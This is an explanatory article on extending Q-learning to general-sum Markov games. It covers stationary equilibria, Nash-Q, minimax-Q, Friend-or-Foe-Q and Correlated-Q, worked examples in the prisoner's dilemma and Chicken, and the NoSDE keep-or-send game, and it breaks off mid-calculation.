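# Q-learning in general-sum Markov games and the threats that stationary strategies cannot express

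## Markov games, strategies and equilibria

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several players who act repeatedly in a situation that their actions can change. At each step, the game is in one of a number of states. The players choose actions simultaneously, and each receives a reward. The state and the actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley published the model in 1953. According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), it was the first general dynamic model of a game.

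Q-learning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. Christopher Watkins devised it in 1989 for a single learner, and researchers have since tried to extend it to Markov games. This has worked well where the players' interests are directly opposed or identical, but much less well in general-sum games, where the players' rewards can be related in any way, so their interests may be partly shared and partly opposed. This is partly because cooperation in such games often rests on threats such as "if you cheat, I will stop cooperating". A player needs some record of earlier play to carry out such a threat, but the strategies that these Q-learning algorithms usually produce depend only on the current state.

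### One learner: decision processes and Q-learning

With a single player, a Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process. In state s the player takes an action a, receives a reward with mean r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because the mean reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the player reached that state. Future rewards are weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ^t.

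The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the player can expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. The optimal Q-values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q*(s′, b),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions b available there. A player who knows Q* needs no further planning. It picks the action with the highest Q-value in whatever state it finds itself.

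Q-learning estimates these numbers without first learning r or P. The learner keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)].

Here α is the learning rate, the weight of the new experience against the old estimate. Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 2, the best entry in the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.6.

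Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The proof also assumes that the environment's rewards and transition probabilities are fixed. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, point out that this assumption fails when the environment contains other agents who adapt.

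Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* gives the proof of a theorem by David Blackwell about discounted decision processes with finitely many states and actions. In any such process, some rule that assigns one fixed action to each state does at least as well, from every starting state, as any other strategy, including strategies that depend on the whole past. Remembering the past brings no advantage because it does not affect future rewards once the current state is known.

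### Several players

A Markov game extends a Markov decision process by replacing the single action with a joint action a, which lists every player's action. Following Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, it consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each player, a reward function r_i(s, a) for each player i, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a discount factor γ and a distribution over starting states. Each player tries to maximise its expected discounted sum of rewards, in which the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, had in mind firms competing for a market, where each period's decisions affect both that period's takings and the market the firms face in the next.

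A player's Q-value now depends on what everyone does, at the present step and at all later ones. If the players follow a joint strategy π from the next step on, then

Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′),

where V_i(s′) is player i's expected discounted reward from s′ onwards under π. For a given state, the Q-values of all players form the payoff table of a one-shot game, the stage game at that state. The multi-player versions of Q-learning work by solving stage games, and they differ in what they take a solution to be.

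When a game has only one state, the players face the same reward table at each step, and the Markov game is an ordinary repeated game. The running example here is of this kind, a prisoner's dilemma with the following rewards per round (player 1's first):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But each player gets only 1 if both defect, compared with 3 if both cooperate. Over an infinite number of rounds, mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) to each player and mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.9, these values are 30 and 10.

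### What a strategy may depend on

In its most general form, a strategy assigns probabilities to a player's actions after every possible history, where a history is a finite sequence of states and joint actions. Narrower classes of strategy use less of the history.

| Strategy | Depends on | Example in the repeated dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | The current state | Always defect |
| Time-dependent | The state and the step number | Cooperate in odd-numbered rounds, defect in even ones |
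| Finite-recall | The state and the last k steps of play | Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last action |
| History-dependent | Everything that has happened | Grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever |

A stationary strategy can be randomized. "Cooperate with probability one half in every round" is stationary because the probability never changes. Terminology varies, and Farina calls a strategy Markovian if it ignores past actions, whether or not it uses the step number, so the term covers the first two rows.

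A time-dependent strategy can change from round to round, but only on a schedule fixed in advance. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman study cyclic policies, a special case in which the players rotate through a fixed list of stationary strategies. They contrast these with tit-for-tat, where a player's next move depends on what the other player has done. A player scheduled to cooperate in round 7 will do so even if the opponent has defected in all six earlier rounds. Schedules are useful when the game ends at a known step, because the best action then usually depends on how much time is left.

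Pavlov, another finite-recall strategy, cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise. Like tit-for-tat, it requires a memory of one round. A player can follow grim trigger with a single bit of memory that records whether anyone has ever defected, but no fixed window of recent rounds is enough. Suppose someone defected long ago and both players have since cooperated by mistake for a thousand rounds. Grim trigger still prescribes defection, but the last thousand rounds look exactly like those of a game in which nobody ever defected.

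### Equilibria and security values

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

Players in a Nash equilibrium must randomise independently of one another, but in a correlated equilibrium they need not. Zinkevich and colleagues describe a correlated equilibrium using a referee, who draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, having heard its part, can do better by playing something else. A traffic light can act as the referee, because a driver who sees red and knows that the crossing traffic sees green has no reason to drive on. In a Markov game the referee can use a different distribution for each state.

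For a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must decide before hearing any recommendation whether to obey the referee throughout or choose its own actions. This is a weaker requirement than for a correlated equilibrium, because a player who has not heard its recommendation has less information for finding a profitable deviation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one. In the one-shot dilemma, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of all three kinds, because a player who always defects gains 1 each time the referee would have had it cooperate.

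A well-known weakness of Nash equilibrium in games with many steps is that it allows threats a player would not carry out. For example, a firm might deter a rival from entering its market by threatening to sell at a ruinous loss forever afterwards. If the rival stays out, the firm never incurs the loss, so the two strategies can form a Nash equilibrium even though the firm would back down if the rival entered. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that would never occur if the players followed their strategies.

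A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of stationary strategies that form a Nash equilibrium from every starting state. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) distinguish it from a stationary equilibrium that only has to hold on average over the game's starting distribution, and may therefore prescribe foolish behaviour in states that play never reaches. Markov perfect equilibria are also subgame-perfect, because with stationary strategies, play after any history is the same as in a new game started from the current state, where the strategies are already in equilibrium. In *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) count simplicity and the absence of non-credible threats among the main attractions of stationary equilibria.

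A player's security value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Formally, it is the maximum over the player's own strategies of its minimum payoff over everyone else's. In the repeated dilemma it is 1 per round, because a player who always defects never gets less than 1, and an opponent who always defects can prevent it from getting more. No equilibrium can leave a player below its security value, since the player could switch to the strategy that guarantees it.

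Shapley (1953) showed how to compute the value a player can secure against a hostile opponent in any two-player discounted Markov game. The method assumes that the opponent's only aim is to hurt the player, which makes the game zero-sum. It starts with arbitrary values for the states, solves the one-shot zero-sum game at each state using those values for future payoffs, replaces the old values with the solutions, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. Shapley also proved that stationary strategies are enough both for the player to secure its value and for the opponent to hold it to that value. The harshest punishment one player can inflict on another is therefore available as a stationary strategy, and the punisher needs memory only to know when to begin.

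### Stationary equilibria exist, and memory cannot defeat them

Shapley's theorem covered two players with opposed interests. In 1964 Fink and Masayuki Takahashi extended it to any number of players with any rewards. Every discounted Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, including one that is Markov perfect. *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (Takahashi, 1964) also allows infinite (compact) sets of actions, and uses a chance of stopping at every step instead of a discount factor. Discounting by γ gives the same expected total as ending the game with probability 1 − γ after each step.

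Farina gives a short modern proof. Fix a stationary strategy for every player. Each player's value v_i(s) in each state is then the unique solution of a system of linear equations, and it varies continuously with the strategies. Let q_i(s, a_i) be the value to player i of playing a_i once in state s and then returning to its fixed strategy, and let g_i(s, a_i) be the gain from doing so, q_i(s, a_i) − v_i(s), or zero if that difference is negative. Now adjust all the strategies at once, moving probability towards actions with a positive gain:

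new π_i(a_i | s) = [π_i(a_i | s) + g_i(s, a_i)] / [1 + Σ_b g_i(s, b)].

This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of strategies unchanged. Every gain must be zero at those strategies. The value v_i(s) is the average of the q_i(s, a_i), weighted by the player's own probabilities, so at least one action the player uses does no better than average and has zero gain. If any other action had a positive gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the adjustment would lower the probability of the zero-gain action, so the strategies would not be unchanged.

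So no player can profit by departing from its strategy for one step. Takahashi considered only stationary alternatives, but a deviation that lasts many steps and depends on what the others do is no more profitable. While the others keep to stationary strategies, they choose their actions in each state with fixed probabilities. Averaging over those probabilities gives the remaining player a reward and transition probabilities that depend only on the state and its own action, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The zero-gain condition is exactly the equation that characterises an optimal strategy in that process, and by Blackwell's theorem no history-dependent strategy improves on it. Daskalakis and colleagues note that against opponents whose strategies depend on time, the player may need to condition its best reply on time but not on past actions.

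The restriction to finitely many states matters. *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (2024), which studies infinite state spaces, cites a 2013 paper by Levy that gives two examples of discounted games with no stationary Nash equilibrium.

The theorem is easy to check in the repeated dilemma. Against an opponent who always defects, a player faces a decision process with one state, in which cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. The player could use tit-for-tat, Pavlov or grim trigger instead, but none earns more than 1 per round. Permanent mutual defection is therefore a stationary equilibrium, even though each player earns a third of what mutual cooperation would bring. Against an opponent who plays grim trigger, the reward for cooperating in the next round depends on whether anyone has defected before, so the player faces a decision process with two states, trigger unpulled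 and trigger pulled, although the game itself has only one.

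## How Q-learning was extended to several players

Every finite discounted Markov game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, but the proof doesn't show how players could find one by playing. In the 1990s researchers began adapting Q-learning to that task. The main obstacle was the term max_b Q(s′, b) in Watkins's update, which values the next state by the best action available there. A learner on its own can take that action, but in a game the best entry in a player's table may belong to a joint action that the other players don't want to take.

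Most of the adaptations keep one entry for every state and joint action, and they share a template. Suppose the players take joint action a in state s, player i receives reward r_i, and the game moves to s′. Player i's entry then changes as follows:

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α [r_i + γ Val_i(s′)].

Here Val_i(s′) is player i's value for the stage game at s′, whose payoffs are the current Q-values in that state. The algorithms differ in how they compute this value, and therefore in what a player has to observe.

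| Algorithm | Value placed on the next stage game | What the player observes, besides the state |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Its best entry, in a table that omits the others' actions | Its own actions and rewards |
| Minimax-Q | The most it can guarantee itself | Both players' actions, its own rewards |
| Nash-Q | Its payoff in a Nash equilibrium | Everyone's actions and rewards |
| Friend-or-Foe-Q | The highest payoff in its table (friend) or the most it can guarantee itself (foe) | Everyone's actions, its own rewards |
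| Correlated-Q | Its payoff in a correlated equilibrium picked by a fixed rule | Everyone's actions and rewards |

### Independent Q-learning

In the simplest approach, each player runs Watkins's algorithm on a table of only its own actions, as if the other players were part of the environment. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that this treats the value of an action as independent of what the others do, and that the maximum over a player's own actions is no longer a sensible value for the next state. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating earns 3 if the opponent cooperates and 0 if it defects. The table's entry for "cooperate" averages these payoffs over the opponent's recent play. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof does not apply because the opponent is changing its behaviour too.

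The approach is easier to justify when all players receive the same reward. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared independent learners with "joint-action learners", which keep a value for each joint action and estimate the other players' strategies from the frequencies of their past actions. A joint-action learner then picks the action with the highest expected value under those estimates. Claus and Boutilier conjectured, but did not formally prove, that both kinds of learner reach an equilibrium in common-reward games if they gradually explore less. The equilibrium may be a poor one even in a game of pure coordination, so they also proposed "optimistic" ways of exploring that make the best equilibrium more likely.

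Later researchers proved convergence for more elaborate independent learners. Ozdaglar and colleagues present learning rules that converge in zero-sum Markov games even when a player cannot see its opponent's actions and may not know it has an opponent. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a method that also covers games where players have identical interests. Each player keeps two sets of estimates, a fast one that tracks what its actions currently earn and a slow one that approximates long-term values. Neither result extends to all general-sum games.

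### Minimax-Q

The first algorithm to use the template was minimax-Q, from Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It is for two players with exactly opposed rewards. A player keeps a single table Q(s, a, o), where a is its own action and o the opponent's, and values the next state at

Val(s′) = max_p min_o Σ_a p(a) Q(s′, a, o),

where p ranges over the probabilities the player could give its actions. This is the most the player can guarantee itself in the stage game. A linear program finds it by looking for the largest number v such that some p earns at least v against every action of the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the answer is v = 0 with probability one third on each action.

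Littman tested the algorithm on a toy version of soccer. Two players move on a four-by-five grid, and one of them holds the ball. They choose their moves simultaneously, and the game carries them out in random order. A player who moves into the other's square loses the ball. A goal is worth one point, and γ is 0.9. Randomising its moves matters for the attacker because a defender who knows where it will go can block it indefinitely.

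Littman trained four players for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. For each algorithm, one player trained against a random opponent and one against another learner of the same type. He then froze their strategies and tested each against a random player, a hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a "challenger" trained with Q-learning to exploit the strategy being tested. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each player won.

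| Training | Against random | Against hand-built | Against challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, fellow learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, fellow learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

Littman attributes the ordinary Q-learner's win rate of 76.3 per cent to luck, because that player happened to learn a defence that was perfect against the hand-built rules. Neither Q-learner won a game against its challenger, because Q-learning looks for a deterministic strategy and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q players should have won 50 per cent of their games against their challengers, so a million steps were not quite enough for them to converge.

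Littman had no convergence proof for minimax-Q in 1994. He recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that the proof came later, with Csaba Szepesvári. In 1996 they proved that minimax-Q finds the correct values in every zero-sum Markov game, as long as the players keep trying every joint action in every state and the learning rates meet the usual conditions. Like the ordinary maximum, the minimax value of a stage game changes by at most ε if no payoff changes by more than ε. Errors in the table therefore shrink by a factor of γ as they pass back through the update, just as they do in Shapley's method. The exploration condition is harder to meet than it was for a single learner. Littman points out that an uncooperative opponent can confine the learner to a small part of the state space, and that the learner may then play extremely badly elsewhere.

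### Nash-Q

The minimax value is a poor guide when the other player has no interest in minimizing one's payoff, so Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. To find an equilibrium, a player needs to know everyone's payoffs, so it keeps a table for each player and updates all of them from the rewards it observes. With n players who have m actions each, the tables hold n × mⁿ entries per state. The player must also solve a stage game at every step. In the two-player case, it can use the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

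The convergence theorem in Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, adds a restriction on the stage games to the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. One of the following must hold in every state and at every step of learning:

- **Global optimum.** The stage game has a joint strategy that gives every player the highest payoff it could get from any joint strategy, and the players use the payoffs of that joint strategy in their updates.
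- **Saddle point.** The stage game has a Nash equilibrium in which no player would be worse off if the others deviated, and the players use the payoffs of that equilibrium in their updates.

The same condition must hold in every stage game of a run, so the theorem does not cover a run in which some stage games have only a global optimum and others only a saddle point. Hu and Wellman's first formulation of the result, in 1998, led to some debate. Shoham and colleagues consider that debate settled by later papers from Michael Bowling, Littman, and Hu and Wellman.

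The conditions work because they reduce the problem to cases that were already understood. A player's payoff at a global optimum is the largest number in its table for that state, as in ordinary Q-learning, and its payoff at a saddle point is the most it can guarantee itself, as in minimax-Q. All global optima of a stage game give a player the same payoff, and so do all saddle points, so it makes no difference which one the players find.

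Games in which everyone receives the same reward have global optima, and two-player zero-sum games have saddle points. Shoham and colleagues say that natural examples of games with either property are hard to find outside these two classes. They add that the condition must hold for all the intermediate tables that come up during learning, so it is unlikely to be met and hard to check in advance.

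The prisoner's dilemma is a rare natural example of a saddle point outside the zero-sum class. In mutual defection neither player gains by cooperating, and each would gain if the other did. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the players have learned that the game is worth 10 to each of them, which is the value of permanent defection. Each entry is then the reward for the current round plus 0.9 × 10 = 9:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
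|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 12, 12 | 9, 13 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 13, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is the original dilemma with 9 added to every payoff, and its only equilibrium is still mutual defection, worth 10. The table is therefore a fixed point of Nash-Q. Permanent cooperation would be worth 30 to each player, but 30 doesn't appear in the table because even the entry for mutual cooperation is calculated with both players defecting from the next round on.

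### Friend-or-Foe-Q

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, turned Hu and Wellman's two conditions into two separate rules. The learner is told in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe. With a friend, it values the next state at the largest entry for that state in its own table, assuming the friend will help bring about that outcome. With a foe, it uses the minimax value. With several other players, it assumes that its friends will work with it to raise its payoff and its foes will work together to lower it. In either case it needs only its own rewards and a single table, because it doesn't have to work out what the others want.

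Both rules have the property that made minimax-Q converge, so Friend-or-Foe-Q converges in any general-sum game. It learns the values of a Nash equilibrium if the game has an equilibrium of the matching type, which is a global optimum for friends or a saddle point for foes. Otherwise, a two-player Foe-Q learner still learns its security value, because it solves the same zero-sum game as Shapley's method.

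Friend-Q can badly overestimate a player's return. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Friend-Q learner's highest payoff comes when it defects and the other player cooperates, so it learns to expect 4 in every round, or a discounted total of 40 when γ = 0.9. If both players use Friend-Q, both will defect and each will get a discounted total of 10.

### Correlated-Q

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced Correlated-Q in 2003. It sets the value of the next state to the player's payoff in a correlated equilibrium of the stage game. As with Nash-Q, a player has to observe everyone's actions and rewards and keep a table for each player. A correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium because its conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a linear program can find one efficiently.

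A stage game usually has infinitely many correlated equilibria, and Greenwald and Hall proposed four rules for choosing among them:

- **Utilitarian:** maximise the sum of the players' payoffs.
- **Egalitarian:** maximise the payoff of the worst-off player.
- **Republican:** maximise the payoff of the best-off player.
- **Libertarian:** each player picks the equilibrium that is best for itself and plays its own part of it.

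To play a correlated equilibrium, the players need the referee or some other shared random signal. If each player draws a joint action independently and plays its own part, their actions are no longer correlated, and the result may not be an equilibrium.

Correlated-Q has no general convergence proof. In two-player zero-sum games, every correlated equilibrium gives a player its minimax value, so the update is the same as in minimax-Q and the 1996 proof applies. For other games, only experiments support the algorithm.

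### One update in the game of Chicken

The differences are easiest to see by running a single update under each rule. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like the other to give way. Suppose the stage game at s′ has these Q-values:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

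A Foe-Q learner acting as player 1 maximizes the reward it can guarantee. Yielding always earns at least 2, while daring may earn 0, and mixing the two does not raise the guarantee, so the value is 2. A Friend-Q learner uses the largest entry, 7, as the value.

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one player dares and the other yields, so player 1 gets 7 or 2. In the third, both players randomise. If player 2 yields with probability q, player 1 expects 6q + 2(1 − q) from yielding and 7q from daring. These are equal when q = 2/3, and player 1 then expects 14/3, or about 4.67.

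In the utilitarian correlated equilibrium, the referee tells both players to yield with probability 1/2 and picks each of the two lopsided outcomes with probability 1/4. A player told to yield knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other was told the same, which makes it indifferent between obeying and daring. If the referee chose mutual yielding any more often, the player would rather dare. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, so it prefers to obey. Player 1's expected payoff is 6/2 + 2/4 + 7/4 = 5.25. The egalitarian rule gives the same result here.

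Now suppose player 1 has just received a reward of 1, its old entry is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1.

| Rule | Value of the stage game | Target, 1 + 0.9 × value | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foe-Q | 2 | 2.8 | 4.78 |
| Nash-Q, randomised equilibrium | 4.67 | 5.2 | 5.02 |
| Correlated-Q, utilitarian | 5.25 | 5.73 | 5.07 |
| Friend-Q | 7 | 7.3 | 5.23 |

The same experience lowers the entry under Foe-Q and raises it under the other rules. The values also don't predict what players following these rules would receive. Two Foe-Q learners would both yield and receive 6 each, three times what they expected, while two Friend-Q learners would both dare and receive nothing.

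Chicken also shows what goes wrong when Hu and Wellman's conditions fail. It has no global optimum, since the players cannot both get 7, and no saddle point, since in all three equilibria a player can lose from the other's deviation. Suppose the players ignore the randomised equilibrium and always choose the lopsided equilibrium with the larger total payoff. Both lopsided equilibria total 9, so an estimation error of 0.01 in one entry can determine which one they choose and switch player 1's value between 7 and 2. A small error in the table can therefore cause a large error in the target, so the argument that errors shrink at every pass no longer holds.

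### The grid-game experiments

Learning may converge even without a guarantee. Hu and Wellman tried Nash-Q in two small games on a three-by-three grid. The two players start in the bottom corners, and on each turn both move one square simultaneously. Reaching a goal earns 100. If both players try to enter the same square, other than a shared goal, they stay where they are and each lose 1.

In one version, each player has its own goal in the opposite top corner, and there are many ways for both to arrive in four moves without colliding. In the other, the players share a goal in the middle of the top row, and a barrier above each starting square stops an upward move half the time. The sure way to reach the goal in three moves is through the middle of the bottom row, but only one player can take it. The other does best to try the barrier, and has an even chance of arriving at the same time.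 With Hu and Wellman's discount factor of 0.99, the player who takes the middle route has an expected discounted reward of about 98, and the one who tries the barrier about 49. Each player would prefer the middle route, as each driver in Chicken would prefer the other to yield.

Hu and Wellman found that the stage games in both versions violated their conditions for convergence. Nash-Q still converged consistently in the game with separate goals, which has a single set of equilibrium Q-values, so the conditions are evidently not necessary. It sometimes failed to converge in the shared-goal game, which has three sets. This difference suggests that having several equilibria with different payoffs causes the failures, though two games are slim evidence for a general rule. In both games, pairs of Nash-Q learners were more likely than pairs of single-agent Q-learners to end up on a jointly optimal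 path, and both players did better even when only one of them used Nash-Q.

Greenwald and Hall reused both grids and added a third, modelled on Chicken, as well as a version of Littman's soccer game. Each trained pair of learners then played for 10,000 moves. In the shared-goal game, Correlated-Q pairs went straight to the goal and averaged about 100 points for one player and 50 for the other, as in the lopsided equilibria. Friend-Q pairs never reached the goal. Friend-Q assumes that the other player will cooperate by going round, so both players kept heading for the middle square and collided on every move. In the game with separate goals, Foe-Q players stayed in their corners to avoid a collision. In soccer, ordinary Q-learning did not converge, while Correlated-Q learned the same values as Foe-Q, as it should in a zero-sum game.

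Correlated-Q therefore did well on this testbed, but the experiments provide little evidence about the value of correlation itself. Shoham and colleagues note that the learners generally converged to equilibria in which the players' actions were not correlated. The good results on a few grids also do not extend to all games, since Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman later constructed games in which updates of this kind cannot find the stationary equilibrium.

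### When players choose different equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, it does not matter if the players choose different equilibria. All equilibria have the same value, and if each player plays its part of a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. In Chicken, however, if player 1 chooses the equilibrium in which it dares and player 2 yields, and player 2 chooses the reverse, both dare and get 0. Their tables also become wrong, because both players use a value of 7 in their updates although no outcome gives 7 to both.

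Hu and Wellman acknowledged the problem from the start, recommending in 1998 that players combine their algorithm with other learning techniques if the game has several equilibria. The selection rules in Correlated-Q address the problem more systematically, but some work better than others. In Chicken, the utilitarian rule selects a single equilibrium. The republican rule leaves a tie, because either player could be the one who gets 7. Under the libertarian rule, each player picks the equilibrium in which it dares, so the players again choose different equilibria and crash.

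The players could break ties by a convention, such as always favouring player 1, but then they have agreed on how to coordinate before they start learning. Shoham and colleagues describe this as assuming an "oracle", and ask why one would use learning to coordinate at all if an oracle is available. They also doubt that being easier to compute is a good reason to prefer correlated equilibria, because the players may have no access to the shared signal that such an equilibrium requires.

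In *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023) try to avoid the difficulty by not solving stage games during learning. In their version of Nash-Q, a player sees neither the opponent's strategy nor its actions. They report a proof that the method converges to a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games with finitely many states and actions, a far wider class than Hu and Wellman's conditions allow.

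### The critique by Shoham, Powers and Grenager

Shoham and colleagues questioned the whole line of work from Nash-Q onwards because its convergence results were weak and it needed an oracle. They accepted minimax-Q, which gives a player a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody has a reason to change strategy, but a player who is not yet in one, or who doubts that the others will play their equilibrium strategies, cannot use it to decide what to do.

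They thought the underlying trouble was that researchers had not said which problem they were trying to solve. They saw four sensible problems. The first is to describe how people learn when others are learning too. The second is for a common designer to build cooperating agents that adapt their way to a good joint policy. The third is to find learning rules that are in equilibrium, so that no player would gain by switching to a different rule. The fourth, which they thought the most suitable for AI, is to find the best way for one agent to learn given the kinds of opponents it is likely to meet. Minimax-Q fits the fourth in the special case of zero-sum games. They concluded that Nash-Q and its descendants fit none of the four.

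*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006), a revision of their earlier paper, lists five agendas. The added agenda is to use learning to compute equilibria and other properties of a game, and Nash-Q may fit there. Ozdaglar and colleagues similarly regard such algorithms more as ways to calculate an equilibrium than as something self-interested players would naturally do, because the updates need coordination between the players and a lot of computation.

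The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in 2007 with a set of replies. Tuomas Sandholm largely accepted the classification and refined it. On the computational agenda, he argued that direct algorithms are often more efficient than learning, but that learning has a role when the rules of the game are unknown, which is the situation Q-learning was designed for. Peter Stone objected to the framing. He wrote that multi-agent learning in AI covers a wider range of problems than game theory can usefully describe, and that whether it could work in complex domains was still an open question. Neither Sandholm nor Stone defended the convergence conditions for Nash-Q. Littman, who had hoped to deal with general-sum games soon after his 1994 paper, later wrote that it was "not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved".

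One of the objections from 2003 would stand even if the players could always agree on an equilibrium. A stage game is only one step of a longer game, and Shoham and colleagues ask why its equilibrium should matter to players who will meet again. Shoham and colleagues illustrate the point with a repeated game that has these rewards:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

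Down earns the row player more than Up, whatever the column player does. The column player's best reply to Down is Left, so the only equilibrium of the one-shot game gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. But if the row player keeps choosing Up, an attentive column player will learn to answer with Right, and the rewards rise to 3 and 2. The row player could then get 4 for a round by switching to Down, at the risk of teaching the column player to go back to Left. Nash-Q does not account for this effect of current actions on the other player's later choices. Because the game has a single state, the future value is the same in every cell of the table, so the row player always chooses Down.

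## Why Q-values do not determine an equilibrium

In 2005 Zinkevich and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing stage-game equilibria can reliably find stationary equilibria in general-sum games. Until then, it had seemed possible that a better rule than those used by Nash-Q and Correlated-Q would work in every such game. These algorithms compute the players' strategies from a table of Q-values, and in some games the table doesn't contain enough information to determine those strategies, even when every entry is exactly right.

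The proof uses turn-taking games, in which only one player has a choice in each state. These games are small enough to solve by hand, with two players, two states and no randomness except in the players' choices.

### The keep-or-send game

In state 1 player 1 chooses whether to keep the game there or send it to state 2. In state 2 player 2 has the same choice. The rewards are as follows (player 1's first):

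| State | Who chooses | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0 and stay in state 1 | 0, 3 and go to state 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3, 1 and stay in state 2 | 0, 0 and go to state 1 |

The discount factor γ is 3/4, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 4 in total. Player 1 wants to be in state 2 if player 2 will keep the game there, because player 1 then earns 3 per step. Player 2 earns 1 per step by keeping, but gets 3 each time player 1 sends. Player 2 may therefore want to return the game to state 1 so that player 1 can send again.

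Suppose first that each player always makes the same choice. There are four combinations, and in each of them one player would rather switch. The last column gives that player's value in the state where it chooses, before and after the switch.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who would switch | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | Player 1, to sending | 4 to 9 |
| Sends | Keeps | Player 2, to sending | 4 to 5.14 |
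| Sends | Sends | Player 1, to keeping | 0 to 4 |
| Keeps | Sends | Player 2, to keeping | 0 to 4 |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last switch leads back to the first row, so the game has no equilibrium in deterministic stationary strategies. Zinkevich and colleagues call two-player, two-state games of this kind "NoSDE" games (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium".

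Fink and Takahashi's theorem still guarantees a stationary equilibrium, and both players must randomise in it. The table shows that if one player's choice is certain, the other always takes a strictly better action, which leads back to one of the four combinations.

A player randomises only if both actions are worth the same to it. If player 1 keeps for ever, it gets 4, so its value in state 1 must be 4. Sending earns nothing now and leads to state 2, so player 1's value in state 2, V₁(2), must satisfy 3/4 × V₁(2) = 4. This gives V₁(2) = 16/3. If player 2 sends with probability q, then

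V₁(2) = q × (0 + 3/4 × 4) + (1 − q) × (3 + 3/4 × 16/3) = 7 − 4q,

so q = 5/12. The calculation for player 2 is similar. Keeping for ever is worth 4 to it in state 2, so its value in state 1 must be 16/3. If player 1 sends with probability p, player 2's value in state 1 is

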